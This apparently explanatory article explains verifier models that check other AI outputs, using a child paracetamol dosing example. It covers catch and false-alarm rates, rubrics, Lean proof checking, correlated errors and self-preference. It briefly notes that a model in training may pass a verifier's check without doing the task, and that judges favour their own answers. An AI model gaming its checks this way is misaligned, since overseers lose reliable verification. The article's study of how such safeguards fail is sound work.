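# Verifier models as a safeguard for AI outputs: domain-specific and general-purpose checking

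## What is a verifier model, and why check one model with another?

A verifier model is a language model that checks another model's answers. Developers use verifiers to train language models, to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and to stop wrong answers before they reach users. Researchers also call verifiers critics, judges, graders or reward models, depending on the model's role.

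In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks a hospital chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The chatbot's model starts from the common figure of 15 milligrams per kilogram but misplaces a decimal point and writes 1,800 milligrams. Before displaying the answer, the software sends it to a second model to check, along with the question. The second model calculates a dose of 180 milligrams and returns the verdict "incorrect". The software then withholds the answer and either has the first model try again or sends the question to a pharmacist.

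The chatbot's model is the answering model, and the model that checks it is the verifier. (An ordinary program can also be a verifier, such as a script that runs tests on code.) The verifier in this case had no reference answer, meaning a known correct answer to compare with, because the hospital did not have the right dose for this child on file. Researchers often test verifiers on exam-style questions, which do have reference answers, but withhold those answers to match this situation. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models this way on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. For outputs with no single right answer, such as a letter that explains a diagnosis, a verifier can work from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that it applies one by one.

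The hospital could use a domain-specific or a general-purpose verifier. A domain-specific verifier has been trained or equipped for a single field, such as medicine, or approved by a regulator for that field. A general-purpose verifier is meant to work across many fields without retraining. Some researchers hope for a universal verifier, which would judge reliably in every field, including those with no answer key. OpenAI has reportedly worked on one.

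### Why a check is wanted

When a language model lacks a fact it is asked for, its output may acknowledge this, or it may be a plausible guess worded as confidently as the model's correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this made for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six broad fields, including health and law. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures the share that got a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. It calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is a plainer name.

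Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, so the newer Astra guesses more than the one it replaced. The same happened at Google, where Carbon's share of correct answers is ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but it guesses more often when it fails.

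These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the questions are hard by design and the guessing rate leaves out everything the model got right. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions is more informative, and it can be calculated from the firm's other scores. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 12 answers per hundred questions are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers only 58% correctly but gives only about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, because it usually declines to answer when it would otherwise have to guess. A user who cannot tell which answers are guesses would therefore see more than twice as many errors from Claude Fable 5.2 on the same questions, even though it answers more of them correctly.

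If a model reliably declined to answer when unsure, a verifier would have less to do, but it would still have some errors to catch. In the nurse's case, the chatbot had the right figure but multiplied incorrectly, a mistake that a test of factual recall would not have exposed.

A person is the obvious checker and is enough for a single drug dose, but people can't keep up with large volumes of AI output. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, observe that AI systems soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly. Offices seem to have much the same problem. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported a survey by the research firm GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Some of them now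 use one AI system to check the facts in another's work. The survey relies on what the leaders remember and are willing to admit, and it doesn't show how many of those bad insights a second model would have caught. A second model would surely have missed some, because two models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. The check can't catch these shared errors, which both the answering model and the verifier make.

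### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can pass a wrong answer, and it can flag a right one. Suppose the hospital's chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong, and the verifier sorts the answers as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Verifier flags | Verifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All answers | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

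The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The precision of flags is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. A pharmacist who has to review every flag will care most about precision, since more than a third of the flagged answers are right. The 20 wrong answers that the verifier missed matter most to the patients.

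Many papers call the catch rate "recall". Recall is the share of a target group that a test finds, but papers choose opposite targets. For Trębacz and colleagues the target is a real bug, so their recall is a catch rate. For Zhou and colleagues it is a correct answer, so their "true positive rate", the usual statistical synonym for recall, is the share of right answers the verifier accepts. The verifier in the table scores 80% by the first convention and 95% by the second. A verifier that accepted everything would score 0% and 100%. In the figures from Zhou and colleagues, the catch rate is the "true negative rate", and the false alarm rate is 100% minus the true positive rate. From here on, "catch rate" means the share of wrong answers caught.

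### A short history

OpenAI researchers trained some of the first verifiers of this kind for school mathematics (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). They had one model write 100 solutions to each practice problem and labelled each solution by whether it ended in the right answer. They then trained a second model to predict the label. Using the second model to choose among new solutions improved results about as much as making the answering model thirty times larger.

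Labels of this sort don't distinguish sound solutions from those that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. To address this, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 individual steps so that the verifier learned where a solution first goes wrong. With its help, they solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a much harder test.

Also in 2023, researchers began using general chat models as judges, giving them written instructions instead of special training. These judges favoured their own writing, a bias that Zhou and colleagues trace through studies from that year on. OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model for finding faults in code, in June 2024. Trębacz and colleagues, who later built the code reviewer that OpenAI's engineers now use every day, drew on CriticGPT's methods but considered it unsuitable for practical deployment.

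### Three jobs

During training, a verifier supplies the reward, which is the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. The verifier scores each answer the answering model writes, and the training procedure adjusts that model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Users never see these scores, but they use the model that was trained on them. Lightman and colleagues write that the resulting system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". For example, if the verifier gives higher scores to long answers, training will produce a model that writes long answers.

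A verifier can also choose the best of several answers. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This only requires the verifier to rank solutions, so if all 100 are wrong, it still returns one of them without warning the reader. Sampling more solutions does not always help. With the smaller of their two model sizes, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. Their explanation is that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

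In the nurse's case, unlike these two, the verifier receives a single answer from a model already in use and has to pass, flag or block it. With no other answers to rank it against, the verifier needs a fixed standard for when an answer is bad enough to stop. This job makes the verifier a safeguard, and the catch rate and false alarm rate directly measure how well it does this job.

A verifier's results in one job do not necessarily carry over to another. Lightman and colleagues measured only how often the solution their verifiers ranked highest was correct, so a hospital could not use their 78% figure to work out how many wrong answers such a verifier would let through. The jobs also have different requirements. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a verifier used in training can be over-sensitive and can draw on extra information about the task. A verifier in use has to infer what the person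 wanted from an incomplete request, and people will switch it off if it raises too many false alarms. They conclude that a single verifier for both purposes risks failing at both.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for verifiers rests on the idea that checking an answer takes less skill than producing one. Cobbe and colleagues call verification "a simpler task than generation in general". If they are right, a weaker verifier can supervise a stronger answering model, and checking an answer will take less compute than producing it.

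Factoring whole numbers is the textbook case of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 by hand means trying one divisor after another, while checking the answer "89 times 97" takes one multiplication. Zhou and colleagues mention factoring along with other examples, such as the discovery of algorithms, where running a program to see how fast it is takes far less work than inventing it. More generally, rejecting an answer should be easier than producing one because a single fault is enough, so a verifier can start with the likeliest weak points. But to accept an answer with confidence, the verifier has to rule out every fault that matters, which can take as much work as answering.

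The experiments with school mathematics lend the idea some support. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large answering model with a small verifier did much better than a small answering model with a large verifier, and that a verifier much smaller than the answering model was still a real help. They suspect that the verifier often relied on rough cues to tell one model's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly. Such cues may be good enough for ranking 100 attempts at a school problem, but they are a weak basis for approving a drug dose.

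Checking one model with another can fail when the mistake is a wrong fact. Suppose the model answering the nurse's question multiplies correctly but starts from the wrong dose, 50 milligrams per kilogram, and so arrives at 600 milligrams. Redoing the multiplication finds nothing wrong. The verifier can catch the error only if it knows the right figure, and a model that knows the right figure could have answered the question itself. Checking a bare fact from memory is no easier than recalling it. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that a model's performance as a judge changes significantly with whether it can answer the question itself. The guessing rates are relevant here too, because a verifier is also a language model and may guess that 50 is fine if it does not know the dose. If the verifier can consult a drug reference, it can look the figure up instead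 of relying on memory.

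## How does a verifier model reach its verdict?

Suppose the hospital's chatbot now gets the arithmetic right and answers: "Give 180 mg of paracetamol (15 mg per kg for a 12 kg child). If the fever persists, repeat every two hours." The dose is correct, but the interval is dangerous. Doses should be at least four hours apart, with no more than four in a day, so a nurse who followed this advice around the clock would give three times the daily limit. A pharmacist would also ask whether the child has already had another medicine containing paracetamol, but the answer doesn't mention this. Whether a verifier finds either fault depends on how it checks the answer.

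### Running a program or a proof checker

The most mechanical check is a program without a language model. A script that multiplies 12 by 15 confirms the 180 mg, and it would have caught the misplaced decimal point in the earlier case. It doesn't check the interval unless a programmer has added a rule for it, and nobody can write a rule for every fault a written answer might contain.

Programs can check outputs far more thoroughly when people can state the whole task in code. Ordinary software tests run code on a few chosen inputs. With a program verifier, the programmer specifies what the code must do, and the verifier tries to prove that it does so on every input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), researchers used the verifier's verdicts as a reward and raised their model's score on one set of coding tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. They also added an integrity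 audit that could overrule the verifier, presumably because a model in training may find ways to pass the check without doing the task.

A language model can write the checking program. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each of several thousand mathematical statements to test whether a proposed counterexample worked. For example, to refute the statement that n² + n + 41 is always prime, a model might propose n = 40, and a program can confirm that the result, 1,681, is 41 times 41. One of the researchers judged 177 proposals by hand and traced no mistaken verdict to a faulty program, but if one verdict in a hundred were faulty, a sample of this size would still contain no faulty verdicts about one time in six.

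The strictest checker is Lean, a program dating from 2013 that checks mathematical proofs once someone has rewritten them as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally check every result that others rely on.

AI has made that bottleneck much tighter. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's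 *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, so the withdrawals don't count against proof checking. They are only weak evidence for it. The same error caused all three withdrawals, and about 55% of all the papers had no Lean code, so a random error would more likely than not have affected papers without it. A stronger argument for Lean is that it rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the previous ones, and a sign error that breaks the argument produces such a step.

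Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem that the paper claims. Xena gives the example of a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but would accept a proof of a misstatement that happened to be true and easy. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI released the code it had and didn't claim that it proved more than this.

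Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, the Xena post reported that many of the papers still lacked this check, though there was no reason to expect them to fail it. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the two statements, which is usually easy but can mean reading thousands of lines of definitions. The difficulty comes earlier for the nurse's question, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes a reply about a sick child safe.

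### Comparing with a reference answer

When the correct answer is already recorded, a program or a model can compare the output with this reference. Developers routinely do this in training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a set-up in which the answering model writes several solutions to each question, and a solution is rewarded if its answer matches the reference.

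If the reference answer for the nurse's question is "180 mg", the chatbot's reply passes even though its two-hour interval is wrong, because the comparison covers only what is in the reference. A longer reference that gave the minimum interval would expose the error, but someone would have had to write it in advance. A program that compares text character by character would also wrongly flag a reply of "0.18 g", which is the same dose. A language model can recognise that the two are equal, but it sometimes makes mistakes of its own.

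### Checking each claim against a source

A hospital rarely has the answer to a particular question on file, but it does have drug references. To use one, a verifier first splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own:

- The usual dose of paracetamol for a child is 15 mg per kg.
- For a child of 12 kg, that comes to 180 mg.
- A nurse can repeat the dose every two hours.

The verifier then searches the reference for a passage on each claim and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The third claim fails here because the reference gives a minimum of four hours. The verifier can also report which claim failed and quote the passage, so a pharmacist can confirm the problem in seconds. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) as one of several methods that make checking more reliable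 by breaking one large judgement into smaller ones.

This method can't find the missing question about other medicines, because it checks only the claims that are in the answer. The verdict also depends on each earlier step. If the splitting step drops the word "paracetamol" from the third claim, the search may return the interval for a different drug. If the reference is out of date, the verifier will approve outdated advice.

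### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric can cover omissions, because its author decides in advance what a good answer should contain. The verifier goes through the criteria and returns yes or no for each. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common way to combine these verdicts, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. An answer that does everything right therefore scores 1.

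Here is an invented rubric for the nurse's question:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose of about 180 mg | +5 | Yes |
| Asks about other medicines containing paracetamol | +3 | No |
| Says when to call a doctor | +2 | No |
| Advises repeating the dose in under four hours | −4 | Yes |

The chatbot's reply scores (5 − 4) / 10, or 0.1. Without the last row, it would score 0.5, and a hospital with a passing score of 0.5 would let it through. If the author had given the dose a weight of +20 and left the other weights alone, the reply would score 0.64 despite the dangerous interval, because in a weighted sum strengths can make up for a fault that ought to be decisive. A safeguard could avoid this by treating some criteria as grounds for blocking an answer whatever its total. The verdict also depends heavily on who writes the criteria and how well they know the field.

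### Judging from the model's own knowledge

Without any of these aids, a verifier relies only on what it learned in training. It may return a verdict at once or write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning lets it redo the multiplication and consider the interval separately, and leaves a record that a person can read. On the nurse's question, such a verifier could find both faults without anyone having planned for them, which none of the more mechanical methods can do. It could also miss both, or object to a correct dose.

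Kwok and colleagues have some evidence that a verifier's written analysis can hold more information than its scores. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, pairs of attempts at computing tasks, one successful and one failed. Working alone, it gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7% of the time. This rose to 80.1% when it also received an analysis that OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 had written of the two attempts. GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores were right only 74.9% of the time, partly because many were ties.

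A verifier with tools can use the more mechanical methods, such as running the multiplication as code and looking up the interval in a drug reference. But the model still selects what to look up, so it may not check the two-hour interval if it hasn't flagged it as questionable.

### How developers train a verifier

A trained verifier needs labelled examples of right and wrong outputs, unlike a general chat model that works from written instructions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, the labels come from reference answers, much as in the work of Cobbe and colleagues. The model receives a question and one of its own solutions, but not the reference answer, and judges whether the solution is correct.

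Newer verifiers often learn to reason toward a verdict through reinforcement learning. The verifier writes its reasoning and a verdict, and a simple rule gives it a reward if the verdict matches the label. Over many examples, the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct verdicts become more common. The mix of examples matters, because if nine solutions in ten are right, a verifier that marks every solution correct will get the reward nine times in ten.

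A larger weakness is that this reward ignores the reasoning. Suppose a verifier flags the nurse's answer on the grounds that 180 mg is too much for the child. The objection is false, but the answer's label is "wrong", so the verifier earns the full reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a paper on verifying images, describes the same gap in its baseline training, where the reward covers only the format and the final decision. It addresses this by having the verifier mark the faulty part of the picture with a box instead of describing it, so that a program can check the box's position by rule.

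*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks mathematical proofs. It adds a second round of checking to determine whether the faults the verifier finds are real, and reports that this greatly reduced the number of invented faults. Labels were also scarce because a proof may be too hard for people to grade quickly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore uses more computing power to check the hard proofs automatically, then trains the verifier further on the resulting labels, without human graders. The risk is that a mistake that survives all this checking becomes a training label and the verifier learns to repeat it.

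### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok and colleagues' method requires no extra training and changes how the software reads a score from an existing model. An ordinary judge model writes a whole number, say from 1 to 5, and the software takes that number as the score. But before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software can instead average all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.

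Take two versions of the chatbot's reply, identical except for the interval. The probabilities are invented:

| Reply | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat every four to six hours | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| B: repeat every two hours | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |

An ordinary judge gives both replies a 4. The weighted average for A is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2, and the same sum for B is 3.8, so the verifier's slight doubt about the two-hour interval now shows in the score. The full method repeats this for several criteria, several times each, and averages the results:

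`R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)`

Here v_g is one of the possible score tokens, p(v_g) is its probability and φ(v_g) is the number it stands for. The innermost sum is the weighted average from the table, C is the number of criteria and K is the number of repeats. If a second criterion gave A an average of 3.6 and B an average of 3.0, the final scores would be 3.9 for A and 3.4 for B.

To choose among many attempts, the software compares them in pairs and adds up the results. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, so Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare only neighbours. Each attempt is shown first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancels out any bias the model has toward either position. They then compare the leaders with all the other attempts. With 20 attempts per task and nine leaders, this method picked a successful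 attempt 67.1% of the time, against 67.4% for comparing every pair, and needed about a quarter fewer comparisons. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time.

The main experiments used Terminal-Bench V2, a set of hard tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary judge, gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. The new method produced no ties. Its accuracy on pairs rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of scoring levels increased from one to 20. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to about 77.5%. The researchers split "is this correct?" into three criteria: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

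Running a verifier several times on the same output and averaging the results has diminishing returns, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

An ordinary score can lose much of the information in a verifier's reasoning, as one pair of attempts shows. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The failed agent stopped waiting and tested its work against an altered copy of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning reliably identified this flaw but described the difference in mild terms. An ordinary judge using a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 runs and scored the successful one higher in the other 12. The new method, with 20 levels, scored the successful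 attempt higher 77 times and the failed one higher 23 times.

Settling the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the improvement to 77 is real. However, the ordinary judge never preferred the failed attempt. The higher score is better when one attempt must be chosen, but a hospital might prefer to keep the ties and send those cases to a pharmacist.

Kwok and colleagues then used the method to pick the best of several attempts in coding and medicine:

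| Test | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Attempt the verifier chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| MedAgentBench (tasks in simulated patient records) | 5 | 70.2% | 73.3% |

These gains are useful but modest. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1% on the first test and 84.4% on the second, so this one achieved between a quarter and two-fifths of the possible improvement.

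More strikingly, when given pairs of videos of robots attempting a task, the method picked the one showing more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best verifier trained on robot data. Size partly explains the difference, since the general model was several times larger. But the same model scored only 70.8% when used as an ordinary judge, below the trained verifiers, so much of the improvement must come from the method.

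All of these results concern choosing between attempts, so they don't include a catch rate or false alarm rate for checking a single answer. The standard prompt has the model score two attempts side by side, so a hospital with only one reply to check would need to adapt the prompt.

Kwok and colleagues call their framework general-purpose, and it works across fields without retraining. However, its prompt casts the model as an expert reviewer in a named domain and has a slot for "domain specific criteria". The researchers designed the coding criteria by hand, and they leave having a model learn or generate criteria for each field to future work. Until then, whoever fills in the prompt has to supply some knowledge of the field. For the nurse's question, that person would need to know that the interval between doses should have its own criterion.

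## How many errors still get through a fallible verifier?

For any verifier, the error rate among the answers it passes depends on the answering model's error rate, the verifier's catch rate and its false alarm rate. Suppose the hospital's chatbot again answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Its verifier now catches 90% of wrong answers, up from 80% in the earlier table, and still flags 5% of right ones. It stops 90 wrong answers and passes the other 10, along with 855 of the 900 right answers. Nurses see 865 answers, 10 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

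In general:

`e' = e(1−c) / [e(1−c) + (1−e)(1−f)]`

Here e is the error rate before the check, c is the catch rate, f is the false alarm rate, and e' is the error rate among the answers that pass. The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. If c equals f, the verifier flags at random and e' equals e.

The same verifier produces 135 flags, and 45 of them, or a third, are false. If the hospital switches to a better chatbot that is wrong only 1% of the time, 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the verifier still catches 90 of them. The error rate among passed answers drops to about 0.1%. But the verifier also flags 5% of the 9,900 right answers, which is 495, so about 85% of its flags are false. The pharmacist now finds one real error in every six or seven flags and may conclude that the verifier has got worse, when it only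 has far more right answers to flag by mistake. To bring the share of false flags back down to a third, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.5%.

The catch rate can also fall for real, because Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect.

The calculation is more complicated when the software retries after each flag. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured a verifier's benefit as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the answering model's original accuracy. This equals e − e', or 8.8 percentage points in the first example. Across 144 pairings of 12 models, this measure predicted the actual improvement well when the software allowed up to ten attempts. But the chatbot gets some questions wrong every time, and each retry gives the verifier another chance to miss the error. If the verifier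 had an independent 90% chance of catching each wrong answer, it would accept one within ten attempts about 65% of the time. A hospital should therefore send the question to a pharmacist after the first few retries.

### Adding a second verifier

A second verifier can catch some of what the first one misses. If each misses a share m of the wrong answers, and their misses are independent, both miss m². If their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss:

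`m² + ρm(1−m)`

The correlation ρ is 0 when a miss by one verifier doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. If each verifier misses 10% of errors (m = 10%), 1% of errors get past both when ρ is 0, and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

The second verifier also adds false alarms. This table shows what happens to the first chatbot's 1,000 answers if a flag from either verifier is enough to stop an answer, assuming that false alarms are correlated to the same degree as misses:

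| | One verifier | Two, independent | Two, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed, of 100 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Right answers flagged, of 900 | 45 | 88 | 66 |
| Error rate among passed answers | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.66% |
| Share of flags that are false | 33% | 47% | 41% |

The hospital could instead stop an answer only when both verifiers flag it. Two independent verifiers would then stop only about 2 right answers but let 19 wrong ones through. The same arithmetic applies to two different kinds of verifier. VerifyBench, for example, proposes a general verifier followed by a specialist.

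Further verifiers may catch almost no additional errors. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models the verifiers' shared failures as a blind spot, a set of errors that none of them can detect. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's errors fall in the blind spot and each verifier misses 10% overall. Two verifiers together miss about 5.3%, three miss just over 5%, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

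### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share errors more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. The overlap can be greater in a specialist field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

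These are shared wrong answers rather than shared wrong verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something closer to a verifier's job by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.39. By a standard formula, k / (1 + (k−1)ρ), where k is the number of judges, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different kind of task, and asking the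 models to reason first didn't change the result much.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, directly measured the quantity in the two-verifier formula. They gave 15 open models true and false claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. Errors in the models' yes-or-no verdicts had a correlation of about 0.25. If each verifier misses 10% of errors (m = 10%), two verifiers would both miss 3.3% of errors at a correlation of 0.25 and 4.5% at 0.39, compared with 1% if they were independent. These models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

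Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

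A hospital can't count shared errors this way without reference answers, but Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check. Their check gives both verifiers a claim and its opposite, such as "the nurse can repeat the dose after two hours" and "the nurse cannot repeat the dose after two hours". A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if both verifiers do this, they share an error. On three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without an answer key, the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect the error when both verifiers consistently accept the dangerous version and reject the safe one.

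### Does a model favour its own answers?

The most convenient way to verify an answer is to ask the same model again, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. If 10% of the original answers were wrong, 7.3% of the answers that passed such a check would still be wrong, or more if it also rejected correct answers.

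The models then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it. Part of this apparent favouritism could come from missing knowledge, because the verifier had already failed the questions behind its own wrong answers but may be able to answer some of the questions that other models got wrong.

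Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using comparisons between two answers. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of the two and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. If the judge picked the substitute as often as it had picked its own answer, self-preference couldn't explain the choice. On average, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, though a smaller real bias remained for some models.

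Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured this bias using answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were not reliably less biased. Having the judge compare answers one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. These results matter most when a verifier ranks answers or supplies rewards. The result from Roytburg and colleagues is more relevant to a safeguard that has to stop wrong answers.

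If a model approves its own errors because it favours its own answers, hiding the original answer should help. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the question again without seeing the original answer, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases.

They had more success with a narrower check. Their method finds a visible detail that would decide between the original answer and a rival one, then has the model check only that detail in a fresh session, with both answers hidden. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that judged independently of the proposed answer. For the nurse's question, a similar check would mean asking for the minimum interval between doses of paracetamol instead of asking whether the whole reply is right.

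### Does a verifier from another developer help?

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that verifiers were most useful for checking models from other families, less useful within their own family and least useful on their own answers. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the answering model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Extra reasoning training made models better at checking other families but worse at checking themselves. One possible reason is that such models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs. Verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall.

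Once the verifier is a different model, changing the developer or model family makes a smaller difference:

| Source | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |

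The last two rows come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from written verdicts. With a second type of classifier, the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

The formula shows why lowering the correlation reduces shared misses so little. If two verifiers each miss 10% of errors, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 but raising both catch rates from 90% to 93% lowers it to 2.8%. A hospital would therefore do better to prioritize a verifier's accuracy over getting it from a different developer. It should also test the pair it plans to use, since the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs.

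Giving the verifier a drug reference or a calculator may help more than choosing a verifier from a different developer, because these tools provide information that the answering model didn't have. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding answers in sources, rather than from consensus among models.

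### Sending doubtful cases to a person

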